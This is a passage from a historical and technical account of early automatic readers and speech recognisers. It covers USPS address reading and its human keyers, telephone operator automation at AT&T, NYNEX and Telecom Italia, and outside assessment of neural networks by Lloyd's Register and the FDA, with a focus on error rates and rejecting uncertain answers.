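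The test measures the encode rate and the error rate. The encode rate is the share of images for which the reader returns a code, right or wrong, so it is slightly higher than the share read correctly. The error rate is the share of wrong codes. Only the error rate requires a person to work out the right code for each envelope, which the engineers called "truthing". So they planned to measure the encode rate on a very large deck and the error rate on a smaller random sample of it.

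The deck was to contain a million recent images of handwritten envelopes from at least 120 of the 251 sites that had a reader. Half would come from 20 sites, with 25,000 images each, and half from another 100 sites. With so many sites, the deck would be less likely to reflect one region's habits. Many addresses in Salt Lake City, for instance, are coordinates on a grid, and a reader that did well in Buffalo might fail on them. The larger samples from 20 sites would presumably also let engineers compare individual sites.

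The designers planned to pick 50,000 images at random from each half for people to label. Random selection prevents staff from favouring legible envelopes, even unintentionally. With 100,000 labelled images and a true error rate of 1%, chance would shift the measured rate by only about 0.06 percentage points either way. Letters from the same site resemble each other, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger, but the estimate would still be far more precise than one based on the 646 business cheques AT&T's engineers used to compare their readers.

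The deck was also to include at least 250,000 printed envelopes, 100,000 of them labelled, scattered throughout. In real use, the reader has to classify each address as handwritten or printed, and a test with only handwriting would miss errors at that step.

Labellers first typed each address as written, and a program converted the text into a code under USPS rules. Using a program kept two labellers from applying the rules differently to the same incomplete address. Only the addresses it rejected went to people with more advanced tools. The Buffalo laboratory also built a tool that let two people label the same image and a third settle any difference. If each labeller independently mislabels one envelope in a hundred, both mislabel only one in ten thousand, and the error goes unnoticed only if they make the same mistake. The tool cannot catch the error when a digit is so ambiguous that both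 labellers misread it in the same way.

The designers planned a review stage in which a supplier could compare its results with the official answers and dispute those it thought wrong, so that it would not be blamed for a labeller's mistake. But a supplier has no reason to dispute a wrong label that matches its own wrong answer, so reviews of this kind tend to lower the measured error rate. The designers also intended to show several suppliers' results side by side, which would help because a competitor that had read the envelope correctly would have reason to object.

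USPS adds new addresses, moves streets from one ZIP code to another and reassigns post office boxes. If the labellers use the March database and the reader uses the June one, a correct June code may count as an error. Lawson and colleagues therefore insisted that both use a database of the same date. This makes the test fair to the software, but it does not measure the effect of out-of-date databases, which can also misdirect real letters.

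To save time, the staff could have the reader itself propose an answer for a person to confirm or correct. This carries more risk, because a tired person may well accept a plausible wrong answer, and the error is then left out of the measurement. The Buffalo laboratory also had a conflict of interest, because it had written the handwriting software that the test was meant to grade. USPS's scoring rules and the random sampling limited how much this conflict could affect the results.

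### Paying suppliers for fewer errors

Lawson and colleagues wanted USPS to impose "a very low threshold of error rate", because wrong codes make delivery more expensive and damage the public's opinion of the post. They gave no number, so there is no published equivalent of the banks' 1% error limit.

USPS did include error rates in its contracts. In 1999 it hired Lockheed Martin to upgrade 255 readers for up to $153.8 million, Mayer reports in *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals*. The readers were then handling about 53% of handwritten mail. The contract offered incentives for exceeding 75% and for reducing the error rate.

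Chow's rule explains why rewarding both makes sense. GAO estimated that it cost USPS $28.18 to have its own employees type the addresses from 1,000 images, or 2.8 cents for each image the machine left unread. If a misdirected letter costs 10 cents, the machine should answer whenever its reading is at least 72% likely to be right. If it costs a dollar, counting the delay and the annoyance, the threshold should be 97%. A supplier that earns money for each letter read and loses nothing on a misdirected one would do best to set no threshold. An earlier contract had created this risk by giving the suppliers a share of USPS's savings, most of which came from typing fewer addresses. An incentive for reducing errors makes the supplier bear part of the cost of a wrong answer.

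The next round of upgrades had the same two aims. A USPS press release set targets of reading 93% of letter mail within three years and cutting errors by up to half. Many accounts report read rates. According to Mailing Systems Technology, the rate for handwritten mail rose from 23% soon after the national launch to 52% in 1998, and eventually to 89%. But none of these accounts gives an error rate from before or after the upgrades. USPS may have measured errors carefully, and the contract would have required it to, but outsiders can judge only the read rates.

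### The people behind the reader

When the Remote Computer Reader rejected an image, the image went over a telephone line to a remote encoding centre, where a keyer read it on a screen and typed enough of the address for a machine to print the barcode. The letter stayed at the sorting plant. This was cheaper than sorting the letter by hand, which USPS said cost more than $55 per 1,000 letters. Machine sorting cost about $5 per 1,000 and keying added $28, for a total of roughly $33.

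USPS used keyers before it had the handwriting software. It began with two contractor-run test sites in 1991 and expected better machines to eventually make the work unnecessary. By 1995 it had changed its mind, and GAO reported that it now planned up to 75 centres with no closing date. GAO calculated that these would need the equivalent of at least 17,000 full-time keyers to process 23 billion images a year. The forecast assumed that the Remote Computer Reader would reduce typing by about a quarter.

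The reader did much better than that. The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) and Srihari and Setlur give figures for the decline, and The Postal Record (2022), the letter carriers' union magazine, continues the series:

| Year | Centres | Images typed in the year |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | 19 billion |
| 2004–05 | 15 | 6 billion |
| 2015 | 1 | 2 billion |
| 2022 | 1 | about 1.1 billion |

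The last figure comes from a daily average of 3 million. The centres employed about 32,000 keyers at their peak and about 870 in 2022. The centre in Wichita, Kansas, closed in 2013, leaving only Salt Lake City, the first to open. USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024) describes Salt Lake City as "the last one still standing", with more than 730 employees. It is therefore probably still the only centre in 2026.

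Machines took over most, but not all, of the work. When the Salt Lake City centre opened in 1994, USPS expected it to run for ten years, but it has now run for more than thirty. According to an undated CBS News story reposted by Postal Times, about 75,000 (2.5%) of the 3 million letters that pass through Utah's distribution centre each day still need a keyer.

The keyers can't work out some of these addresses either. One letter gave the address as "The yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore". It had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the right local post office, hoping someone there would know the house. According to the Salt Lake City manager, Canada Post representatives visited the American operation, decided against copying it, and chose instead to require customers to print their addresses.

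### Idle hours, Christmas and the keyers' own mistakes

The cost of a refusal varied with the keyers' workload. In the 1990s, USPS paid keyers even when the sorting plants sent too little mail to keep them busy. At Christmas there was too much mail, and the Salt Lake Tribune reported that many keyers worked twelve hours a day, six days a week, for almost a month, and that managers sought volunteers for sixteen-hour shifts.

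In 2022 a keyer processed 879 images an hour on average, so 3 million images a day took about 3,400 hours of typing, or some 430 eight-hour shifts. The centre employed twice that many keyers and was hiring 100 more. Days off and holidays explain much of the difference, and the uneven flow of mail probably explains some of the rest. Shifts started every fifteen minutes around the clock, with the most keyers at work after noon and the fewest at 4 a.m.

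Sharing the work nationally reduced the waste. At first, each terminal served one city, and keyers had to change seats when another city fell behind. Later, any keyer could work on images from anywhere in the country, so when Albuquerque was busy and Tampa was quiet, keyers who would otherwise have been idle could work on Albuquerque's mail. Sharing doesn't help at Christmas, when every city is busy at once.

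USPS knew less about the keyers' accuracy than about their speed. In 1995, contractors earned a bonus for exceeding 650 images an hour and paid penalties for falling below 640 or for inaccuracy. USPS had a programme to measure the contractors' errors but did not use it at its own centres. It was still negotiating with the unions over how to monitor accuracy. GAO found that USPS's own centres had processed about 2.8 billion images in 36 weeks. If the keyers mistyped 1% of those images, they misdirected or delayed up to 28 million letters.

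By 2022 the centre tested its keyers on speed and accuracy twice a week. This is an improvement, but keyers who know they are being tested may not type as they do at the end of a long December shift. USPS did not publish an error rate for keyers that could be compared with the machine's, and the comparison would be difficult anyway because keyers see only the envelopes the machine rejects. Live mail also gets less scrutiny than the test deck. The designers wanted two people to label the deck and a third to settle differences, while a rejected letter normally gets about four seconds from one keyer.

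Closing 54 centres saved a lot of money, but it left the country with a single place to send refused images. "We're a single point of failure," the Salt Lake City manager told the Tribune. "If we go down, it affects the whole country." As the reader improved, the centre's workload also became more sensitive to small changes in the share of letters the machine could read. If the machine reads 99% of letters and a new style of envelope reduces that to 98%, the keyers get twice as many letters.

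If the reader failed completely, the keyers could not replace it. The reader processed about 47 billion pieces of mail a year by Lockheed Martin's count, or nearly 130 million a day, while the keyers handled 3 million images a day in 2022. USPS relied on a second machine for that kind of failure. In 1999, each reader consisted of two servers, one of which was only a backup.

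## Speech recognition on the telephone: small vocabularies and a human operator

Most telephone speech recognisers of the early 1990s used hidden Markov models rather than neural networks. These models represent a word as a chain of short stages, each with statistics on how that part of the sound varies between speakers. The recogniser picks the word whose chain makes the recording most probable.

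Some engineers were already trying neural networks on the same jobs. Holt, Skinner and Nguyen (1992), in *Automating operator services using automatic speech recognition*, reported 99% accuracy in early experiments with a hybrid that routed calls by spoken name. But by the time a neural hybrid began answering calls all over Italy in 2001, telephone companies had already spent more than ten years learning how to serve the public with an unreliable recogniser.

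That practice depended on the customer still being on the line when the machine made a mistake, an advantage that systems reading cheques and letters lacked. The machine could repeat the question, ask the customer to confirm the answer, or bring in an operator within seconds.

### Five words and everything else callers say

In 1985 AT&T began to study whether a machine could handle calls that needed an operator only to settle who would pay. *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* (Wilpon, 1994) describes a task in which the machine had to recognise only five responses. The caller could name one of four kinds of call (collect, calling card, person-to-person or bill to a third number) or say "operator" to get a person.

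Callers did not always keep to the five words. *Speech recognition employing key word modeling and non-key word modeling* (Lee, Rabiner and Wilpon, 1997), a patent on AT&T's method, describes a large trial with live calls at an exchange in Hayward, California. Of every 100 callers, 65 said a command word by itself, 17 said one along with something else, and 18 said none. One caller said, "Um? Gee, ok I'd like to place a calling-card call." Wilpon puts the share of utterances with extra sounds, including background noise, at about 20%.

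Most recognisers of the time were designed for recordings that contained only words from their list and silence. Given a whole sentence, such a program still had to output one of its five words, just as the digit reader had to output a digit when given a coffee stain.

AT&T used word spotting to pick out commands from the surrounding speech and noise. Its engineers trained an extra model, called a sink, on everything that was not a command, such as coughs, line noise and "I'd like to make a". One sink model worked almost as well as several. They then gave the recogniser a simple grammar that allowed any amount of sink sound before and after the command word. The program searches for the sequence that best explains the whole recording, so in "I want to make a collect call please", "collect" matches its own model and the rest matches the sink.

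Wilpon, Rabiner and colleagues (1990), in *Automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech using hidden Markov models*, measured 99.3% accuracy on command words spoken alone and 95.1% on words embedded in other speech. With Hayward's mix of callers, the machine would have correctly recognized about 98% of those who said a command word. Without word spotting, it would have been unreliable for the 17 callers in 100 who tried to cooperate but said more than the command word.

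The sink resembles the rubbish class in AT&T's cheque reader, but its training examples were harder to get because the engineers needed real callers to learn what people say to a machine.

The 18 callers who said no command word were a harder problem. According to Wilpon, recognisers could detect when two words on their list were about equally likely (ambiguity, in the terms used for cheques), but had great difficulty detecting that a caller was talking about something else (novelty). Wilpon also complained that researchers had long treated recognition as having two outcomes, right and wrong, and had neglected the third possibility of making no decision. Speech researchers came to that possibility rather late, since Chow had analysed it for character readers in 1957.

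The winning word's score, like a cheque's raw penalty, was a poor basis for rejection, because it also varied with the speaker and the telephone line. Engineers therefore added a second check, utterance verification, which tests whether the winning word fits the sound. *Utterance verification improves closed-set recognition and out-of-vocabulary rejection* (Colton, Fanty and Cole, 1995) reports that this reduced errors from 12% to 4.8% on a task with two words, "male" and "female", in which half the recordings contained neither. That is still a high error rate for a vocabulary of two words.

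### AT&T puts the recogniser into service

AT&T tested the service, Voice Recognition Call Processing, in Dallas, Seattle and Jacksonville in 1991 and 1992. Wilpon reports that it automated about 95% of the calls that were candidates for automation. In 1989 the telephone company Ameritech had introduced a simpler service, built by Bell-Northern Research, that achieved the same percentage. It only had to recognise whether the person receiving a collect call said yes or no to the charge.

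These figures are harder to interpret than the banks' 50/49/1 because they are percentages of candidate calls, not all calls, and do not divide the remaining 5% into refusals and errors. A refusal takes a few seconds of an operator's time, while an error may put a charge on the wrong person's bill. Wilpon expected the service to automate more than a billion calls a year by the end of 1993. At a success rate of 95%, another 50 million or more would fail each year, and it matters a good deal how many of those would reach an operator.

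AT&T announced the national launch in March 1992. It planned to replace 3,000 to 6,000 operators, up to a third of the total (*AT&T Will Cut Up to a Third of Its Operators*, Los Angeles Times, 1992). Callers could say "operator" at any time, and an operator would also join the call if a caller seemed to be having trouble. According to AT&T, four in five users in the Dallas test had rated the service good or excellent.

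The main operators' union accused AT&T of launching before it had finished testing, to frighten workers ahead of contract talks. Since Wilpon dates the trials to both 1991 and 1992, some testing may well have continued after the announcement. Lauren Weinstein, a consultant, predicted that the system would hang up on a person who answered "I don't know" instead of "no". Word spotting does nothing to prevent this and could even cause it, because "know" and "no" sound the same and the program looks for the word without understanding the sentence.

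AT&T also limited the damage a faulty recogniser could do. *Automation of telephone operator assistance calls* (Dowden, Hemmeter and colleagues, 1993) is a patent for an automated operator's position that exchanged the same messages with the telephone switch as a human operator's desk. The switch was already designed so that bad data from one desk could not affect more than one call, and this protection also applied to the machine. If the machine could not recognise the caller's speech, or if its program did not cover the type of call, it sent the switch a message requesting a human operator. The switch handled this as an ordinary transfer between two desks, so AT&T did not have to rewrite the switch's most delicate software.

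### Wilpon's conditions for a suitable service

Wilpon accepted that recognisers would keep making mistakes and asked which services could work anyway. Wilpon argued that the first successful ones would be simple, with a vocabulary of perhaps fewer than ten words. They would build on existing services, for example by letting callers speak a digit instead of pressing a key. They would also tolerate errors, so that a mistake caused the user little inconvenience.

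AT&T's service in Spain, which started in 1991, had all three. Fewer than 5% of Spanish telephones had tone keypads, so callers chose from menus by saying *uno*, *dos* or *tres*. Two choices led to one of nine recorded topics, and a caller who reached the wrong topic could try again. The recogniser identified 98% of words spoken alone, and AT&T expected at least 95% accuracy across all responses.

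Wilpon also listed questions that a company should answer before it builds a service, including "What is the maximum tolerable error rate?" Others concerned noise, malicious users and the accuracy customers would expect. Wilpon left each company to set its own error limit and gave none for AT&T's service. The banks had set such a limit for cheque readers. Without one, a trial can show that customers like a service, but not whether its error rate is acceptable.

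The tolerable error rate depends partly on who benefits. Callers may forgive a machine's mistakes if it offers them something new, such as share prices by telephone, but Wilpon warned that they may not be sympathetic if it replaces an operator to save the company money. AT&T's operator service was of the second kind.

The error rate allowed for each word must be lower if the machine has to get many words right in a row, as with ZIP codes. In *Applications of Speech Recognition in the Area of Telecommunications*, Rabiner expected a recogniser to get at least 10% of 16-digit credit card numbers wrong until the error rate per digit fell below 0.5%, and called building such a service before then "a formula for failure".

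### NYNEX's recogniser that was right half the time

NYNEX, the telephone company for New York and New England, had automated a task of this kind in 1990. When someone dialled an out-of-service number, some older exchanges could not send that number to the company's intercept system, so an operator had to ask the caller for it. The new service let callers key in the number or say it to a commercial speech recogniser.

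Yashchin and Ortel (1991), in *Experience with speech recognition in automating telephone operator functions*, analysed 1,636 recordings from the service. About a third contained no speech, and another 14% contained extra words. On the 881 recordings that consisted only of digits, the recogniser got 85% of digits right but only 49% of whole numbers. If errors had been independent, only 32% of seven-digit numbers would have been correct, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain recordings. This makes a reject option more useful, because a recording with several errors is easier to detect than one with a single error.

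NYNEX accepted a number only if it had seven digits, scored above a confidence threshold and began with the three-digit code of a real exchange. Just 282 recordings passed, and the recogniser had read 91.5% of them correctly. If all 282 came from the 881, the effect was as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer every time | 432 | 449 | 0 |
| Apply the three checks | 258 | 24 | 599 |

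The checks removed about 95% of the errors but also discarded 174 correct answers. Two of the checks relied on outside knowledge of what a valid answer looks like rather than on the recogniser's confidence. The grammar of amounts on a cheque and the postal service's list of addresses provide the same kind of knowledge.

The result, with 29% read correctly and nearly 3% wrong, would still have fallen far short of the banks' requirement. NYNEX could tolerate more errors than a bank because a caller who heard an announcement about the wrong number could dial again.

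Calls that failed the checks went to an operator. Ortel and Yashchin (1993), in *The VOIS project in retrospect*, report that after three years and about 9 million calls, the service had cut operators' traffic by 85%. The reduction is surprisingly large for a recogniser that accepted only a third of clearly spoken numbers. It is partly explained by the 55% of automated calls in which callers keyed in the number instead of speaking it. Some callers may also have got through on a second attempt, and anyone who hung up reduced the operators' traffic.

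Ortel and Yashchin also used recordings made after the launch to work out how NYNEX could have changed its acceptance rule to automate more calls. By then the company had retired most of the old exchanges, so the finding came too late to help this service much.

### Testing with people who did not know they were in a test

Laboratory tests did little to predict such results. Poza, de la Torre and colleagues (1991), in *An approach to automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech*, found that a telephone news service in Spain recognised far fewer words in the field than in the laboratory. The main reason was that callers replied in fluent sentences when asked for single words.

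NYNEX studied this behaviour before automating more services. Its engineers attached equipment to ordinary operators' workstations, played recorded questions to real callers and recorded the replies. The callers did not know they were taking part in an experiment. Spitz reports on 34,000 of these recordings in *Collection and Analysis of Data from Real Users*.

NYNEX could make a recogniser more useful without changing the program, by rewording the prompts callers heard. When the machine asked directory callers for a city, the share who replied with only a city name ranged from 15% to 64%, depending on the prompt. In a trial of the intercept service, an introduction explaining that the service was automatic raised the share of callers who said something other than plain digits from 4.9% to 19.2%.

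Callers also spoke differently to people than to machines. When a human operator asked which number they had dialled, 40.6% used words other than plain digits, three times the share with automatic prompts. A company would underestimate how many calls it could automate if it studied recordings of its operators, and would probably overestimate the number if it tested volunteers in a laboratory. Only a trial with the actual prompt and unsuspecting customers gave a fair estimate, and the company had to repeat the trial whenever it changed the prompt.

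### Asking the caller to check

A telephone service can check its answer with the customer, which a cheque reader cannot do. Suppose a recogniser gets 90% of city names and 98% of yes-or-no replies right, and the service asks each caller to confirm the city. Out of 1,000 calls, the recogniser gets 100 cities wrong. Those callers all say no, but it hears two of them as saying yes, so two errors get through. It also hears 18 of the other 900 callers as saying no when they said yes. If the service sends every call it hears as a no to an operator, the operators receive 116 calls, and the error rate drops from 10% to 0.2%.

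The caller's reply, like a deposit total, can catch even the errors the machine made with high confidence. Getting that reply adds a few seconds to every call, including the 90% that the machine got right the first time.

Rabiner recommends a quicker version, called implicit confirmation, in which the machine's next sentence includes the answer it recognised. NTT, the Japanese telephone company, had used it since 1981 in a banking service with a vocabulary of ten digits and six control words. A customer who said "one, one" heard "You are asking for your account balance", followed by the next question. AT&T's operator service replied to a request for a collect call by thanking the caller for placing one. Callers don't have to say yes, but the method relies on them to notice mistakes and object.

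The machine could also do part of the job and leave the rest to an operator. In a trial for Bell Canada, callers chose English or French and said the name of a city. As Wilpon describes the plan, an operator then took over with this information on the screen. Lennig (1995) reports in *Directory Assistance Automation in Bell-Canada* that the system partly or fully automated more than 89% of calls over six months, using a vocabulary of 1,700 city names and synonyms. Much of this may have been partial automation, which saves only seconds per call but is safer, because the operator is already talking to the caller and can correct a wrong city at once.

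In 1996, NYNEX began playing recorded questions to directory assistance callers before connecting them to its operators. It started with parts of the Bronx and three suburban counties, moved on to Manhattan, and planned to cover the rest of its territory gradually over the summer, according to its press release (NYNEX, 1996). If the prompts had confused callers, the company would have found out before most of its customers heard them.

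### Telecom Italia's neural hybrid

In early 2001, Telecom Italia, the national telephone company, went further with a service that tried to complete directory enquiries without an operator. It developed the service with the speech technology company Loquendo. The Italian directory had more than 25 million entries. About 3.5 million of them were businesses, which were the subject of around 80% of calls.

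This recogniser did contain a neural network, which it used in the first of two passes over each recording. The network estimated how well each slice of sound fitted each stage of a hidden Markov model, and the program produced a short list of likely names. In the second pass, a conventional hidden Markov model without a neural network rescored those names. Combining the scores from both passes improved accuracy and gave a reliability score for the best name.

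The need for reliable rejection influenced the basic design. In *Directory Assistance*, Popovici, Andorno and colleagues (2001) considered recognising continuous speech, which would have let callers phrase requests freely, but decided against it partly because reliable confidence measures and rejection were harder to develop for it. Their recogniser instead treated each complete business name as one long word from a fixed list. Large general speech models, now used to write medical notes among many other things, work without such a list.

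Andorno, Laface and colleagues (2001), in *Toward Automatic Adaptation of the Acoustic Models and of the Formulation Variants*, tested the reliability score on 8,775 replies to the question about the city, with 9,325 city names to choose from. The table shows shares of all replies:

| | Certain and right | Certain but wrong | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 51.4% | 0.4% | 48.1% |
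| Improved models | 68.4% | 0.5% | 31.1% |

The original figures look very similar to the banks' 50/49/1, but with less than half the errors. The recogniser's best guess was wrong for 12.8% of replies, and the score marked nearly all of these as uncertain. About three quarters of the guesses marked as uncertain were right.

When the city was uncertain, the machine could ask for the province or region, which gave the designers an option between answering and calling an operator. Because declining to guess caused so little trouble, Chow's rule justified a high threshold for accepting an answer. For business names, the machine could ask for the street address. It also read its best version of the name back to the caller for confirmation. If all this failed, or if the score stayed too low, an operator took the call.

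Andorno and colleagues acknowledge that the reliability score was unreliable for words outside the vocabulary. The second pass could not fix this because, like the cheque reader's confidence formula, it compared only answers the program had already produced.

### Learning from the calls passed to operators

The service depended heavily on its operators. Popovici and colleagues' data from a platform in Turin in February 2001 included about 340,000 business calls that the machine had completed and about 700,000 that it had passed to operators. If those numbers reflect the actual traffic, the machine was completing only about a third of business requests.

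One reason was that people do not ask for a business by its exact directory name. The designers had written rules to turn each entry into several likely phrasings, so that "Bar Ristorante La Forchetta d'Oro di Mario Rossi" could also match "Pizzeria La Forchetta d'Oro". In early tests, these phrasings covered only about 40% of what callers said. Staff then transcribed 20,216 calls that the machine had passed to operators and linked each one to the telephone number the operator had given out. New rules based on these calls raised coverage to more than 60%.

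The operators labelled the machine's failures as a by-product of their normal work. Unlike the labellers of the US postal service's test deck, they had to find the right answer for a waiting customer.

Transcribing millions of calls by hand was impractical, so the engineers automated the search for missing phrasings. For each call, the recogniser also transcribed the sounds without matching them to any name. Only about two thirds of the sounds in these strings were correct on real calls. But when hundreds of people ask for the same thing, their strings form a cluster, and the string closest to all the others is usually a good transcription, because the random errors differ from call to call. In 458 failed requests for the railway information line, the program found a cluster of 198 around "stazione centrale" (central station), a phrase the designers had not included.

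Popovici and colleagues first tried the method on calls the machine had completed, where they could compare the results with phrasings already in the system. About 55% of the clusters matched a known phrasing exactly, and nearly 90% matched closely.

In *Learning New User Formulations in Automatic Directory Assistance* (2002), Popovici, Andorno and colleagues then applied it to 7.2 million business calls that the machine had passed to operators in May and June 2001. They found about 27,100 clusters, covering 525,000 calls. Roughly half the clusters were close to phrasings the system already had. After removing useless entries such as "doctor", they had 12,300 new phrasings, which covered 184,000 calls. One was "Ikea", for which the program found 511 similar requests. The nearest name in the system's vocabulary was "dike".

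The new phrasings covered only 2.6% of the transferred calls, so adding them all would not have changed the service much. In about 340,000 other calls, the caller used a phrase already in the system's vocabulary and still ended up with an operator. The engineers explain that the confidence score could be too low even when the name was right, or the caller might not know the address. Adding vocabulary would not fix either problem. The engineers also used the method to find out why particular phrasings had high rejection rates, and to calculate how many calls to each telephone number the machine completed and how many it passed on.

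Telecom Italia could have learned more from these calls. The engineers did not have the numbers the operators had given out in the 7.2 million calls, because linking them to the recordings was still too cumbersome. They had to group the calls by city alone and have staff match each new phrase to a business, which the operators had already done when they answered the calls.

Transferred calls also don't include the errors the machine made with confidence. If it gave a caller the wrong restaurant's number and the caller accepted it, the call counted as completed. The caller would discover the mistake when the wrong restaurant answered, but Telecom Italia would learn of it only if someone complained or the company checked a sample of completed calls.

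## What outside assessors asked of neural networks in the 1990s

Banks, post offices and telephone companies tested their machines for their own purposes and could accept any error rate they could afford. A company that wanted to use a neural network in a ship's engine room or a medical laboratory also had to satisfy an outside assessor.

Lloyd's Register, a British company that has issued safety certificates since 1760, mainly for ships, expected to receive such requests soon. It also assessed software, but its usual methods relied on programmers being able to specify the algorithm in advance. Developers train a neural network because they can't do that, so Lloyd's Register commissioned Aston University in Birmingham to work out a method. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996), a thesis from the project, openly describes the commercial motives. The first company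 to offer such assessments would have an advantage over its competitors, and Lloyd's Register could be liable if a system it had certified caused an accident.

### The Aston and Lloyd's Register guidelines

*Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* (Nabney, Paven and colleagues, 1997) compares the program that trains a network to a compiler, which translates the source code people write into machine code. The training program is short and conventional, so an assessor can check it in the usual way. The trained weights correspond to the machine code and are about as hard to read. The data correspond to the source code, so the guidelines require developers to control the data as strictly as any other project document.

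An assessor had to check both how the developers had worked and whether the finished network met its specification, because neither check was enough alone. Developers had to state at the start what would count as success and how they would measure it. They also had to record their random numbers, because nobody could rebuild the same network and confirm its results without them. Training starts from random weights, and developers often split their data at random.

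The network also had to perform well on data it had not been trained on, and Paven adds that developers should not touch the test data before the final test. The 1989 digit reader would have broken this rule, because its engineers used the test digits to choose the rejection thresholds.

Lloyd's Register kept the full guidelines confidential at first, but Fischer (1997) printed part of them in a second thesis with the same title. Under one rule, a network that sorts inputs into two classes needs at least as many training examples as its number of weights divided by the highest tolerable error rate. A network with 100 weights therefore needs 2,000 examples for a 5% limit and 10,000 for a 1% limit. The guidelines also require that every test have pass and fail criteria, and that the software tested be identical to the software under assessment. Developers must also design some way to detect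 unfamiliar inputs.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, argued that industry was slow to adopt neural networks partly because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. One likely source of errors was input that differed significantly from the training data, so Bishop measured how unfamiliar each input was and studied how this affected the reliability of the output. Bishop demonstrated the method on a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines.

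The measure depends on data density, meaning how thickly the training examples lie around a given input. Paven explains it with two training points, to which this example adds numbers. Suppose an engineer trains a network on readings from an engine, half of them taken at 1,000 revolutions per minute and half at 3,000. The engineer estimates the density by centring a bell curve with a standard deviation of 400 on each speed and averaging the two curves. The density at 800 is then ten times the density at 2,000, because 800 is close to many examples and 2,000 is far from all of them. A simple range check would reject a new reading at 800 because it lies outside the range of the training data, but would accept a riskier one at 2,000.

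The engineer then sets a density threshold, perhaps one that flags the most unusual 1% of the training readings, and the system raises a warning whenever the density at a live input falls below it. This catches the measurements far from both classes that Chow's rule missed, because the density there is almost zero.

Novelty detection is also an easy form of monitoring, because nobody needs to know the right answers. If the share of flagged inputs rises from 1% to 5%, the inputs have changed, and the operator can investigate before anyone has counted errors.

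The method has two serious limits. First, as an engine's parts wear, it may behave differently even when its readings are familiar, and the density will not show this. Paven therefore also wanted operators to compare the network's predictions with what happened and to look for a growing bias. Second, density is hard to estimate when there are many inputs. Ten measurements, each divided into ten bands, have ten billion possible combinations, and almost none of them will appear in any training set.

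### The assessment of a sleep monitor

Nabney and colleagues tried the guidelines on Questar, a commercial product that Oxford University had developed with Oxford Instruments to help doctors detect sleep disorders. Questar analysed an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity, and rated how awake the patient was in each second of the night. It took ten seconds to analyse a night of sleep. Doing this by hand took about an hour and gave only one rating for every 30 seconds of the recording.

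The assessors praised the testing. The developers had compared Questar with hand-made charts on 7,200 samples, checked it against a second expert and tried it under clinical conditions. The samples covered two hours of sleep if each lasted one second, or sixty hours if each lasted thirty. The charts were also an uncertain standard, since Paven notes that doctors considered 80% agreement between two experts very good.

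The specification was weaker, and the main developer told the assessors that the team had not used it much. It contained no numerical performance targets. The developers settled on targets only at the end of the project, and a system is likely to meet targets chosen after its results are known. The developers agreed that earlier targets would have been useful.

They also had not asked doctors how much each kind of mistake would matter, so they did not have the costs that Chow's rule requires. Paven thought they had underestimated the stakes too, and argued that they should have treated the product as safety critical because someone with an undetected sleep disorder may drive while drowsy.

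The assessors also found problems with unfamiliar data. The developers had given Questar's outputs error bars, ranges meant to contain the true value with a stated probability, but these were unreliable on new data. The developers knew that Questar tended to classify unfamiliar signals as wakefulness, yet the product did not monitor for such signals. This error could easily mislead a doctor, because Questar was supposed to detect brief awakenings. The developers had prepared for one known disturbance, muscle activity, by training a separate network on it. They had not tested whether different makes of EEG recorder gave different readings, and error bars calculated from the training data would not reveal such a difference.

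The other case study was an early prototype for controlling a car engine's ignition timing. It also lacked precise performance targets, and its developers had not tested their assumption about the noise in the data. Aston was both developing this system and helping to assess it, so the assessment was not fully independent, although staff from Lloyd's Register took part.

Nabney and colleagues were sympathetic about the missing targets, because nobody can predict how accurate a network will be before training it, and a precise target set at the start may therefore be arbitrary. They suggested deriving a minimum from safety needs and costs, then tightening it after a feasibility study, a step that developers often skipped. They expected such problems to fade as the technology matured, and noted that much conventional software was badly specified too.

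### PAPNET and the Food and Drug Administration

Unlike the Questar assessors, who could only advise, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, could keep a product off the market. In 1994 it received an application for a product that contained neural networks.

PAPNET, made by Neuromedical Systems of New York State, examined Pap smears, samples of cells from the cervix that laboratories check for cancer and its early signs. A technician searches tens of thousands of cells on each slide for a few abnormal ones, and laboratories missed about 30% of abnormal smears, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Scientists Urge Approval Of Papnet*. PAPNET ranked the cells on a slide by how abnormal they looked and enlarged the top 128 for a person to judge. It did not accept or reject slides, so a person judged 128 cells even from a healthy smear. Banks had the reverse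 arrangement, in which the machine read cheques first and people handled those it rejected.

Two months before the application, the FDA had published advice for makers of such devices, *Points to Consider for Cervical Cytology Devices* (1994). The agency explained that American laboratories did more than 50 million Pap tests a year and found about 2 million abnormal, so a small difference in a device's performance could have major consequences. The advice was not binding, but it was much more detailed than anything the banks or telephone companies published.

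The FDA first asked for a statement of intended use, which set out what the device was for and who would use it. The maker then had to write the full trial plan before collecting any specimens. The FDA observed that poor planning was the most common reason applications failed, and that a badly planned study was almost impossible to fix afterwards. It wanted the final production model, not a prototype, tested at three to five sites in different places, with at most one belonging to the maker. The people reading the slides were not to know each other's results or the device's. The maker had to account for every patient it left out.

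The advice also required makers to state openly that a device's performance was unknown on conditions too rare to turn up in a trial, and to plan studies after the launch to measure it. The FDA might also require makers to test the software on the full range of expected specimens if the device left little room for human intervention, a type it called "black box". Finally, makers had to measure how tired users became and set a limit on their workload, whereas the post office had no comparable published limit for its keyers at Christmas.

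Neuromedical Systems had run its trial for 18 months at ten laboratories, with 12,052 samples from 10,003 patients, according to *Neuromedical Systems, Inc*, a report on the application in the trade newsletter The Gray Sheet. The trial must have started more than a year before the FDA issued this version of its advice.

An FDA advisory panel reviewed the evidence in August 1995. In a test of 1,247 smears, PAPNET caught 517 of the 534 abnormal ones, or 97%. The company also looked at 228 women with cervical cancer and found 72 whose earlier smears laboratories had misread. It said PAPNET could have led to a diagnosis at least a year earlier for 92% of those women, or about 66.

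The 97% figure does not take false alarms into account, so a device that flagged every slide would score 100%. False alarms matter more in ordinary practice, where about 4% of smears are abnormal, than in that test, where about 43% were.

### How intended use limited the evidence needed

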